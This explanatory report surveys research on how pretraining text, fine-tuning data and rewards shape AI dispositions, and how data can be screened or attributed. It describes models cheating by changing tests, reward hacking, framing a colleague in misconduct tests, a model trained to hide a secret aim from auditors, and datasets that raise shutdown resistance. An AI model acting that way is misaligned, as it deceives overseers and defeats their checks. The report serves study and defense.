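Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested for self-fulfilling misalignment, in which text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave worse. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline started from the *Deep Ignorance* project's unfiltered model and was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, software removed documents that discussed AI or described evil nonhuman minds, about 9 percent of the corpus. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of their training. In one model's artificial documents, AI systems misbehaved when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved well.

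The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation, such as designing a successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The artificial documents had described situations similar to those in the questions based on articles, but not to those in the questions based on textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
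|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best available evidence for Anthropic's public claim, because removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices. However, the filter removed neutral discussions of AI as well as frightening ones, so the result does not isolate the effect of the frightening ones. About a third of the model's choices on the article questions were still misaligned, although it had read almost nothing about AI.

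The third row is harder to square with the claim. More than five billion tokens about misbehaving AI systems raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains enough such stories for more of them to make little difference. But a model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so even the 51 percent does not reveal an overall preference for misconduct. (An average could hide strong preferences that differ from one question to another.)

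The good documents had a much larger effect. The researchers had generated an average of 2,815 of them for each article question, so the model had in a sense been trained for those questions. The fall from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions largely answers the objection that this preparation explains the results. Tice and colleagues suggest that good documents work better than filtering because they often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model that has read nothing about AI has no such example to follow.

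All four models then went through identical post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model previously trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, and the baseline did so 34 percent of the time. The gap between them shrank from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25 after it, so the documents still had an effect.

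The model trained on text about misbehaving AI ended up better aligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target, although bad documents could do lasting harm under other training schedules. The timing of the good documents mattered less. After post-training, the rate was 13.2 percent for a model trained on them throughout its earlier training and 15.2 percent for one trained on them only in the last 1 percent. Someone assessing the corpus would therefore need to know when a model read each document and what training followed, as well as what the document said.

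The models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than managing a company's email. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so the researchers could not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The good documents also lowered the models' scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points and did not prevent emergent misalignment. Post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to produce capable agents, which is the most important limitation for a comparison with rewards. The experiment shows that text can shape how a small model chooses, but leaves open whether that influence would last if training strongly rewarded something else.

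### How a reward multiplies what a model already does

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples as it trains, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect beforehand. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a common version of what training tries to maximize, which subtracts a penalty from the average score, E[r(o)]:

E[r(o)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

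π stands for the model's current probabilities and π_ref for its probabilities before this stage. KL measures how far the first have moved from the second, and β sets the penalty for moving. A standard result gives the probabilities that would maximize the whole expression:

π(o) ∝ π_ref(o) × exp(r(o)/β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the earlier model in place of the prior and the reward in place of the evidence. Each output starts with the probability that pretraining and fine-tuning gave it, and the reward multiplies that probability.

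Suppose a model attempts a very hard programming problem, and software gives it 1 point if its program passes the tests and 0 if not. Before training, the model solves the problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts. Once in 100, it cheats, for example by changing the tests. If β is 0.2, a point multiplies an attempt's probability by about 148 before all the probabilities are scaled to add up to 100 percent:

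| Attempt | Before training | Score | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.1% | 1 | 5.7% |
| Cheating | 1.0% | 1 | 56.6% |
| Failure | 98.9% | 0 | 37.7% |

Cheating remains ten times as common as honest success because both receive the same score. If the model had begun by cheating only once in 10,000 attempts, the same reward would have raised that rate to just 1.3 percent. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, and it can make new kinds of attempt more likely. Even so, the calculation explains why text and reward often both contribute to bad aims. Earlier training determines how often the model initially makes each kind of attempt, and the reward then makes the high-scoring kinds more common.

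*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) reports this interaction in language models. The models wrote programs for number puzzles, and the researchers could check separately whether a program passed its tests and whether its mathematics was correct. They put examples of cheating into the fine-tuning data, as might happen by accident when a developer trains on another model's answers. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1 percent of the data contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task.

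In this case, a careful look at the data could have prevented the harm. Unlike the numbers from the owl-loving model, a cheating program is visibly wrong to anyone who checks the mathematics. But a reader who judged the danger by the 1 percent share alone would greatly underestimate it.

### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests, which is mainly a nuisance in itself, might also learn to deceive supervisors in situations that have nothing to do with programming. Wang and colleagues propose this hypothesis in a survey. They argue that any score is a simplified stand-in for what people want, so very different outputs can earn the same score. A model that repeatedly gains from the gap between the score and what people want could learn a general strategy of satisfying whoever is scoring rather than doing the task.

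In November 2025, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that rewards can produce bad aims. Models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat the study directly, because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

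Two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS were trained on programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and asked the model not to exploit them. All four models still learned to exploit them for reward under most training settings.

In the other version, the prompts did not mention the weaknesses. The researchers instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them, such as news articles and blog posts. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Golechha and colleagues gave the models that cheated six tests of wider misconduct, including one on framing a colleague, and trained each model with two random seeds:

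| Model and run | Average misconduct over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct came from the one test about a colleague. The results also varied between runs with the same documents, tasks and scoring rule. The researchers repeated the training with the weaknesses fixed, to separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning in general. The 32-billion-weight Olmo clearly behaved worse when it could cheat. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo, because it had drifted slightly toward misconduct even without cheating.

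Reading the documents made the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS model behave worse even before any reinforcement learning, although the documents were only supposed to convey facts about the weaknesses. Anthropic had seen no such effect in its model. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts that described the weaknesses, misconduct fell in the larger GPT-OSS model and rose in the other three.

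Golechha and colleagues report that their models cheated consistently but became misaligned inconsistently. Rewarding cheating can therefore contribute to wider misconduct but does not reliably produce it. Some feature of Anthropic's models, tasks or training may make this spread more likely, but nobody outside the company can identify it without access to them.

Telling a model during training that it is allowed to exploit the scoring may prevent the cheating from spreading to other bad behavior. With this method, called inoculation prompting, the model still earns points by cheating but no longer disobeys anyone by doing so. Anthropic's study counted it among the measures that worked, and Tice and colleagues describe it as one of the best current defenses against emergent misalignment. The explanation is probably the same as for the insecure code that users had requested for a lesson. The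 reward and the rewarded action stay the same, but the added sentence changes what the model learns about itself from them.

This makes it hard to attribute the resulting misconduct to the reward alone. The method also leaves the developer with a model that cheats, so it is a way to contain damage from scoring flaws that nobody has found. If the developer knows about a flaw, fixing it is better.

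### Goblins

The clearest case of a reward changing a public product is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 began mentioning the creatures much more often still.

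At the time, ChatGPT let users pick a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. If the models had picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that mentioned the creatures with other outputs for the same tasks. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favored the outputs with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

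OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, so later training used more text that mentioned goblins. OpenAI found many of these mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

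By then, the quirk no longer depended on the Nerdy personality that had started it. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy setting, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

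GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data was full of goblins because an earlier reward had favored them. An investigator who had only that data could truthfully have said that the model's goblins came from text. OpenAI's account does not explain why a reward for playful language favored goblins in particular, so the preference may well have originated in human writing about nerds or in some accident in how the company built the scoring. The account also comes from OpenAI's own investigation, as does its explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

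The word "goblin" was easy to notice because it is out of place in an answer about a spreadsheet. If a reward slightly favored flattery or overconfidence, that behavior could spread in the same way, and few users would recognize it as a quirk.

### Reward Reports

If scoring rules can shape a model this much, they need documentation too. The policy paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) names data, model and reward as the three basic elements of any machine learning task. Datasheets already covered data and model cards covered models, so the paper proposed Reward Reports for reinforcement learning, which would describe what the system optimizes.

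Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed the reward report format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, which argues that data documentation cannot reveal the risks of a system that generates and changes its own data. Predictive policing is one of its examples. If software sends more patrols to places with more recorded arrests, the patrols make more arrests there, and the next version of the software learns from those arrests. The objective matters even when the data stay the same, since a program that predicts traffic will suggest different routes depending on whether it minimizes travel time or fuel use.

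A Reward Report asks designers what they are optimizing and why, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Unlike most datasheets, it is supposed to change as long as the system is in use, with a record of each update. For the hiring assistant, which learned from recruiters' approval of its rankings, part of one might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the system optimize? | Recruiters' approval of each ranking |
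| Why this measure? | It is available at once, while job performance takes a year to assess |
| What are the designers assuming? | Recruiters approve of a ranking because the best applicants are at the top |
| What would show that they are wrong? | Approval rises, but the people hired do no better at their jobs |
| How could the system change its own data? | Recruiters hire from the top of the list, and those hires become the next training records |
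| What has changed since launch? | In June, recruiters began to see only 20 names instead of 50 |

None of this appears in the ten years of hiring records. The third and fourth answers would give an auditor a reason to check whether the model had learned to please recruiters, one of the procedures that could explain why it ranked women lower, but they would not show whether it had.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a full example report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Other examples cover DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommendation service MovieLens, and a traffic control project. The team also started a public GitHub collection that others can add reports to.

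A Reward Report for the Nerdy personality would have recorded that OpenAI was rewarding playful language, and could have committed the company to checking whether the style spread to other settings. It would not have mentioned goblins, because nobody knew that outputs mentioning them got higher scores. OpenAI discovered this only when software compared thousands of the model's outputs with their scores.

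## Can software predict or trace a disposition from the data?

OpenAI explained the goblin habit by working backward from answers that users had already seen, but it would have preferred to learn about the habit before training. Some researchers are building software that forecasts what a model will learn from a dataset. Others use training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a trained model's behavior.

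Developers already need such tools. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset about business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, it turned out that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

### Adding a dataset's average to a model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effect of a fine-tuning dataset without changing any weights. They suspect that examples with a hidden preference leave a faint trace in the activations of any model that processes them, and that software can amplify the trace.

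First, the model reads each of the n training examples. The software records its activations at the last token, h₁ to hₙ, and averages them separately for each layer:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The same model then answers test questions while the software adds this average to its activations, a, in every layer. The number α sets how much to add:

a′ = a + αh

Finally, the software calculates how often the altered model shows the behavior:

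P = average over test questions x of Φ(M(x; a′))

M(x; a′) is the altered model's answer to question x. For a preference, Φ is 1 if the answer names the favored thing and 0 otherwise. The forecast change is the difference between P and the unaltered model's rate.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, and three training examples produce (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4). Their average is (3, 2). If a test question produces (1, 5) and α is 0.5, the software changes the activations to (2.5, 6), and the model uses these to complete its answer.

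Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets designed to pass on a preference by subliminal learning. People and language models had screened the data for any sign of it. The panda dataset contained lists of numbers, and the others contained ordinary requests with short answers. The researchers made a forecast for the model Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned it on each dataset and asked for its favorite animal, leader or place:

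| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected anything in any of the datasets, even though GPT-4o's instructions explained subliminal learning and, for the Reagan data, listed themes to look for. The activations therefore contained information that both methods missed.

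The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, at 22 percent compared with an actual 98 percent. For New York, the method predicted a rise, but the model's preference fell. It also fell, to 0.8 percent, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar data without the hidden preference, so something else about the fine-tuning probably caused most of the fall. The method may have detected the hidden preference for New York but missed this much larger effect.

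The published forecasts also benefit from hindsight. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In a smaller test with four examples from the Reagan data, the forecast was 15.6 percent when α was 1 and 17.6 percent when it was 2. At 3, it fell to zero because the model produced nonsense. The researchers suggest using the largest α that leaves the model coherent, which a developer could do without knowing the outcome. But that value depends on how much disturbance the model can tolerate, and there is no obvious reason this should match the effect of training.

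Forecast changes below a threshold also counted as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks. This makes the method look better at leaving harmless data alone.

Wang and colleagues then tried to forecast whether fine-tuning would make a model more likely to answer 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of them. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised the rate to 41.85 percent if the instructions included safety topics and 44.85 percent if they did not. The forecasts, 47.25 and 52.10 percent, were too high but in the right order.

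For the data with safety topics, subtracting twice the average raised the rate to 48 percent, slightly more than adding it did, which weakens this result. If both changes make the model less safe, the increase may come partly from disturbing its activations rather than from what a model learns from the data. Not every disturbance raised the rate, though, since adding random numbers lowered it to 35.68 percent.

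### Persona vectors

A developer who is worried about a particular trait can look for it more directly. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as malice, the difference between a model's average activations with and without the trait. Software can then measure how far any set of activations, a, lies in the direction of the vector, v:

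score = (a · v) / |v|

If a dataset's answers score much higher on a trait than the answers the model would normally give, training on them may strengthen that trait. Ye and colleagues list persona vectors among the methods that could screen data before training.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that movement along such a vector accompanies changes in behavior. Training data written in the character of someone evil moved a model's activations further along the "evil" vector than incorrect advice did, and the model then showed the trait more strongly. The measurement compared activations before and after fine-tuning, so it helps explain a model that has already been trained. A forecast would have to use only the model from before fine-tuning.

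A forecast also requires the vector to exist before the training in question. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, some from early in pretraining. Adding these vectors to the finished assistant's activations still changed the corresponding traits. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only strengthens or weakens it. The experiment shows that these vectors persist through later training, but post-training could still add others that the researchers didn't look for.

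Another approach is to learn the forecast from earlier training runs. Zhang and colleagues measured models' activations on test questions along 150 random directions, then fitted a statistical formula to the alignment scores the models received after fine-tuning. Such a formula needs results from already fine-tuned models, so it would be most useful to a company that trains many similar models.

### Asking a language model to read the data

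Software can also try to predict a disposition by reading the training examples, without access to the model that will train on them. To test such forecasts, Ye and colleagues automatically searched for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in unrelated situations. They found 6,575, each with about 150 prompts and answers. The eight behaviors they searched for included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

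Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviors each dataset would produce. They were right 63 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, was right 86 percent of the time.

The language model did well partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets produced. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning simply made the model being trained more willing to discuss shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. When they counted only the behavior that each dataset was designed to produce, the language model scored 57 percent and the people 21 percent, with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Larger language models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

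None of these percentages applies to ordinary training data, because most of the search favored datasets that fooled other language models.

Ye and colleagues found the datasets by training one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then trained five other models on them, with up to 14 billion weights, and 72 percent of the datasets increased the intended behavior in all five. They conclude that these side effects are largely properties of the data rather than of one model. This is good evidence for the data-and-context account, and it suggests that someone could forecast some effects by reading the data, without knowing which model will be trained on it.

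The evidence is weaker for the effects that are hardest to foresee. Dataset effects that language models had correctly predicted appeared in all five other models 84 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for effects that every language model had missed. Any statistically detectable increase counted as an appearance, however small. Some effects also did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same dataset again.

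### How influence functions work

Attribution starts with a behavior and estimates how it would have changed if training had put slightly more emphasis on one example. A developer could measure an example's effect by retraining the model without it, but doing this for 5,900 examples would take 5,900 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of each example from a single trained model. Koh and Liang applied them to machine learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues used them in 2023 to study how large language models generalize.

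Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the formula:

dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m)

The left side is the influence of example m, meaning how fast the behavior φ changes as training puts more emphasis, w_m, on that example. On the right:

- θ* stands for the trained model's weights.
- ∇ℓ(θ*, z_m) lists how the error on example z_m would change if each weight increased slightly.
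- ∇φ(θ*) lists how the behavior would change if each weight increased slightly.
- H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights move away from θ*. The sharper the curve, the more firmly the data as a whole hold the weights in place, and the less one example can move them. The formula therefore uses its inverse, H⁻¹.

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces error.

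A model with one weight, θ, shows what the formula does. Its task is to guess a number, and its training examples are 1, 2 and 6. If the error on each example is half the squared difference, the best weight is their average, 3. Each example adds 1 to the Hessian, so H is 3. Let the behavior be the guess itself, so that ∇φ is 1. For the example 6, ∇ℓ is 3 − 6 = −3, and the influence is −1 × 1/3 × −3 = 1. Removing an example reduces its emphasis by 1, so the formula predicts that the guess will fall from 3 to 2 without the 6. The same calculation works for the other examples:

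| Example removed | Predicted guess | Actual guess after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

The formula predicts the direction of every change and ranks the examples correctly, but underestimates how much each one matters. It is exact only for very small changes in emphasis.

Applying the formula to a language model introduces further errors. The formula assumes that training reached the lowest possible error, which may not be true. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, and some leave it out and check whether training on an example would change the weights in a similar direction to training on the behavior.

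### Retraining on examples chosen by influence

Paulo and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, tested such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to 44 varied questions were misaligned. They estimated how much each example had contributed, removed a fifth of the data and trained the model again, with 12 combinations of random starting weights and example orders for each choice:

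| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers afterward |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

WildGuard, a program that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful, correctly classified all the bad advice as harmful. The researchers ranked the examples by WildGuard's confidence, but this ranking was less useful than influence for deciding which examples to remove. The differences were larger when the researchers trained on only a tenth of the data. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, while training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

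Filtering the dataset by these scores would not make it safe. A model trained without the most influential fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, so a developer who knew that all the advice was bad should discard all of it.

Influence is more useful when good and bad examples are mixed. Paulo and colleagues made a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, WildGuard scored 0.9998 at telling the two apart, and influence scored 0.9171. Yet removing the examples with the most influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked as most harmful. Apparently some bad examples contribute much more to misalignment than others, and a program that recognizes bad advice does not identify which ones.

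People also find it hard to tell influential examples from uninfluential ones. One of the most influential answers told a paralegal who wanted to work in software to learn only outdated languages like COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. The first is more obviously absurd, and influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident. But when a language model rated the examples on such qualities, choosing training data by those ratings worked less well than choosing it by influence. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

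The scores also depended on the model. Removing data according to a model's own scores worked best for OLMo, and generally for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from other models also helped, but less. On car advice, the rank correlation between different models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between copies of one model trained with different seeds. On career and educational advice, some correlations between models were negative.

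Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on the bad advice, so the dataset's overall effect carried over across models. The models differed in which examples contributed most, but this does not contradict what Ye and colleagues found.

Attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete account, and that someone in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company disputing whose data caused a harm might be tempted to do this, which is a good reason to check attribution by retraining where possible.

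### Villains in a stand-in corpus

Fine-tuning on bad advice may strengthen tendencies that a model acquired in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of text those tendencies came from. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

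Researchers fine-tuned four models on harmful advice and, for comparison, on good advice about the same subjects. They then looked for features that were more active in the misaligned versions. When they strengthened selected features in the well-behaved versions, about a fifth of those features caused misconduct. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" one. Strengthening it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the results were not just due to disturbing the model.

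To trace the features to text, the researchers ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The documents came from a public corpus because the models' developers have not published their pretraining data. Stories about villains, accounts of domination and manipulation, and sarcastic political writing ranked highly. Many of the documents were blogs, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters.

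This correlation fits Anthropic's suspicion that Claude learned to blackmail from fiction, but doesn't prove it. A document can activate a feature without having helped create it, just as a new detective novel can remind a reader of Sherlock Holmes.

Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on the documents, after a language model had removed web clutter but kept their content and tone. In the most misaligned case, 4.6 percent of answers were misaligned and 32 percent were incoherent. They then had a language model write new requests and answers based on the same documents. After training on these pairs, up to 10.8 percent of answers were misaligned, with only 5 percent incoherent. Similar pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect.

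Both the subject and the form of the documents therefore contributed. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the effect of form came from the format of a request and an answer or from something about text written by a language model. A developer who removed villains from the fine-tuning data because of the first result might be removing text that does little harm in that form.

Adding or removing such documents during pretraining would directly test where the features came from, but Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do this. Tice and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with text about AI, but not with text about villains in general.

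### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps changing as it generates its own training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". He first taught the model this response with a few supervised examples, then strengthened it by giving extra reward to some early attempts that contained QZXBT.

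In an earlier version of the experiment with nearly the same design, Nautiyal confirmed the cause by retraining the model without the specially rewarded attempts. The retrained model used the word 15 to 35 percentage points less often. Removing the same number of randomly chosen attempts made no difference.

Several attribution methods found the responsible attempts more often than chance would, with about 40 percent of their selections correct rather than about 9 percent. But Nautiyal also ranked the training steps only by how much each one would change the weights, ignoring the behavior, and this did as well or better in two of the three runs. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a step changes the weights only if some attempts earn more than others. The extra reward created such differences, so the largest steps often contained specially rewarded attempts. When Nautiyal compared only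 the steps from the period with extra reward, no method did much better than chance.

He also scored individual attempts, but the results changed from one run to another and sometimes when he generated new text from the same model. The tokens of the invented word itself gave a more consistent signal, which suggests that attribution might work better on parts of an answer than on a whole one. The experiment shows that a method can appear to work without identifying what taught the behavior. It used one small model and an artificial behavior, so attribution might still work in larger systems.

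Nautiyal's logs also show a documentation problem. They contained hashes, short codes computed from each attempt, rather than the text, so he had to generate new attempts from a saved copy of the model when he wanted to score individual ones.

### Why a dataset description is not enough

None of these methods can run on a datasheet:

| Method | What it needs from the data | What it needs from a model |
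|---|---|---|
| Adding average activations | The examples | Activations before fine-tuning |
| Persona vectors used as a screen | The examples | Activations before fine-tuning, with and without the trait |
| A language model as reader | A sample of the examples | Nothing from the model to be trained |
| Influence functions | The examples | The weights after training, and answers that show the behavior |
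| Tracing features to documents | The corpus or a substitute | Activations and a sparse autoencoder |

Software could not calculate an average activation from a summary of the data such as "lists of numbers". Most of the methods also need a particular model, so a company that fine-tuned two models on one dataset would have to calculate the averages or influence scores separately for each. A language model that reads the examples avoids this, but it can only forecast what the data tend to teach models in general.

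Computing time limits some methods more than others. On one high-end chip, Wang and colleagues' panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took about seven and a half minutes, while fine-tuning the model took 42 minutes. At that scale, a careful developer could train the model and test it. The time saved would matter more for training that takes weeks, but the method has been tried only on fine-tuning. Attribution requires at least one completed training run, and checking it requires more runs.

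Mixed datasets are a harder problem for forecasts based on averages. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every example in a biased dataset came from a biased source, which helps explain why four examples were enough to forecast a rise in the preference for Reagan. They leave mixtures to future work. If a share p of a dataset carries a hidden preference, its average is:

h = h_ordinary + p × (h_hidden − h_ordinary)

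A p of 1 percent was enough to teach Khalifa and Khan's models to cheat, but it leaves only a hundredth of the difference in the average. Raising α to compensate would amplify everything else in the average by the same amount, and an α of 3 already produced nonsense in the Reagan test.

Developers also have to decide what to look for, because Wang and colleagues' method requires test questions, a persona vector requires a trait, and an influence function requires a behavior to measure. Knowing where the data came from can help them choose. Askin and colleagues found that when a student learned subliminally from a given teacher, the data affected how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher determined where it appeared most strongly. A developer could therefore look for the teacher's worst behavior first.

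A language model can suggest other behaviors to test. Ye and colleagues asked one to read each dataset and list four possible side effects, without telling it which behavior they had in mind. For 19 percent of the datasets, none of the four matched that behavior. The method is useful for choosing tests, but it would be risky to test only the behaviors the model lists.

An investigator with the hiring assistant's training records and weights could estimate which past decisions contributed most to the gap in how it ranks men and women, then check by retraining without them. But if the assistant also ranked applicants lower for having studied in the evenings, the same calculation would not reveal it unless someone measured that too.

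## How much would an outsider have to see?

Outside auditors usually don't know in advance what to measure, and the developer may refuse to share its training records or the model's weights. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data, so it matters how much an auditor could learn from it. The most direct test of what auditors need is Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

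### A model with a secret aim

The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The researchers had a language model write blog posts, academic papers and other documents that presented the flaws as real, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. They then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws, for example by putting chocolate into recipes, and held back the other five.

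The finished model also exploited flaws that this second stage had left out. According to the documents, reward models rate all 52 behaviors highly, and the behaviors have nothing else in common. Learning 47 of them as separate habits would not explain why the model also adopted the other five, so Anthropic concludes that the model behaves this way to get high scores.

At first the model's answers readily revealed this. To make the audit harder, the researchers also trained it never to reveal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such disclosures.

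An outsider could not infer the aim from either set of training data alone. A datasheet for the second stage might list 47 odd habits, but nobody could predict the other five from them. A datasheet for the documents would describe articles about AI training, and learning from those articles did not by itself make the model exploit any flaw. But someone who had both, and noticed that every habit matched a flaw described in the articles, could have guessed the aim before training. That would be much easier than detecting a love of owls in lists of numbers, because the articles describe in plain words what reward models supposedly score highly.

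### What the four teams found

The teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them received a representative sample of its training data and one received none. Their access to the model also varied. After the teams had investigated freely, the researchers told them about one of the 52 behaviors, then asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to explain that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and to list those errors.

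| What the teams tried | What they saw |
|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | Many odd answers |
| Asking it to rate its own character | 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy |
| Starting its answer with a made-up private note about what not to mention | Sometimes, a reminder to itself not to mention reward models |
| Examining its activations with sparse autoencoders | Features that connected the odd answers to training text about flaws in reward models |

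Three teams won, and the team without access to the training data failed. Clues like these led the winners to the very small part of the training data that described the flaws. They could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. A single researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes.

This result suggests that access to the data matters a great deal. It doesn't suggest that reading the data is enough, because the winners could also question or examine the model. The teams had different access to the model, so we can't tell from the game how much of the losing team's failure came from the missing data. Anthropic itself advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the four teams.

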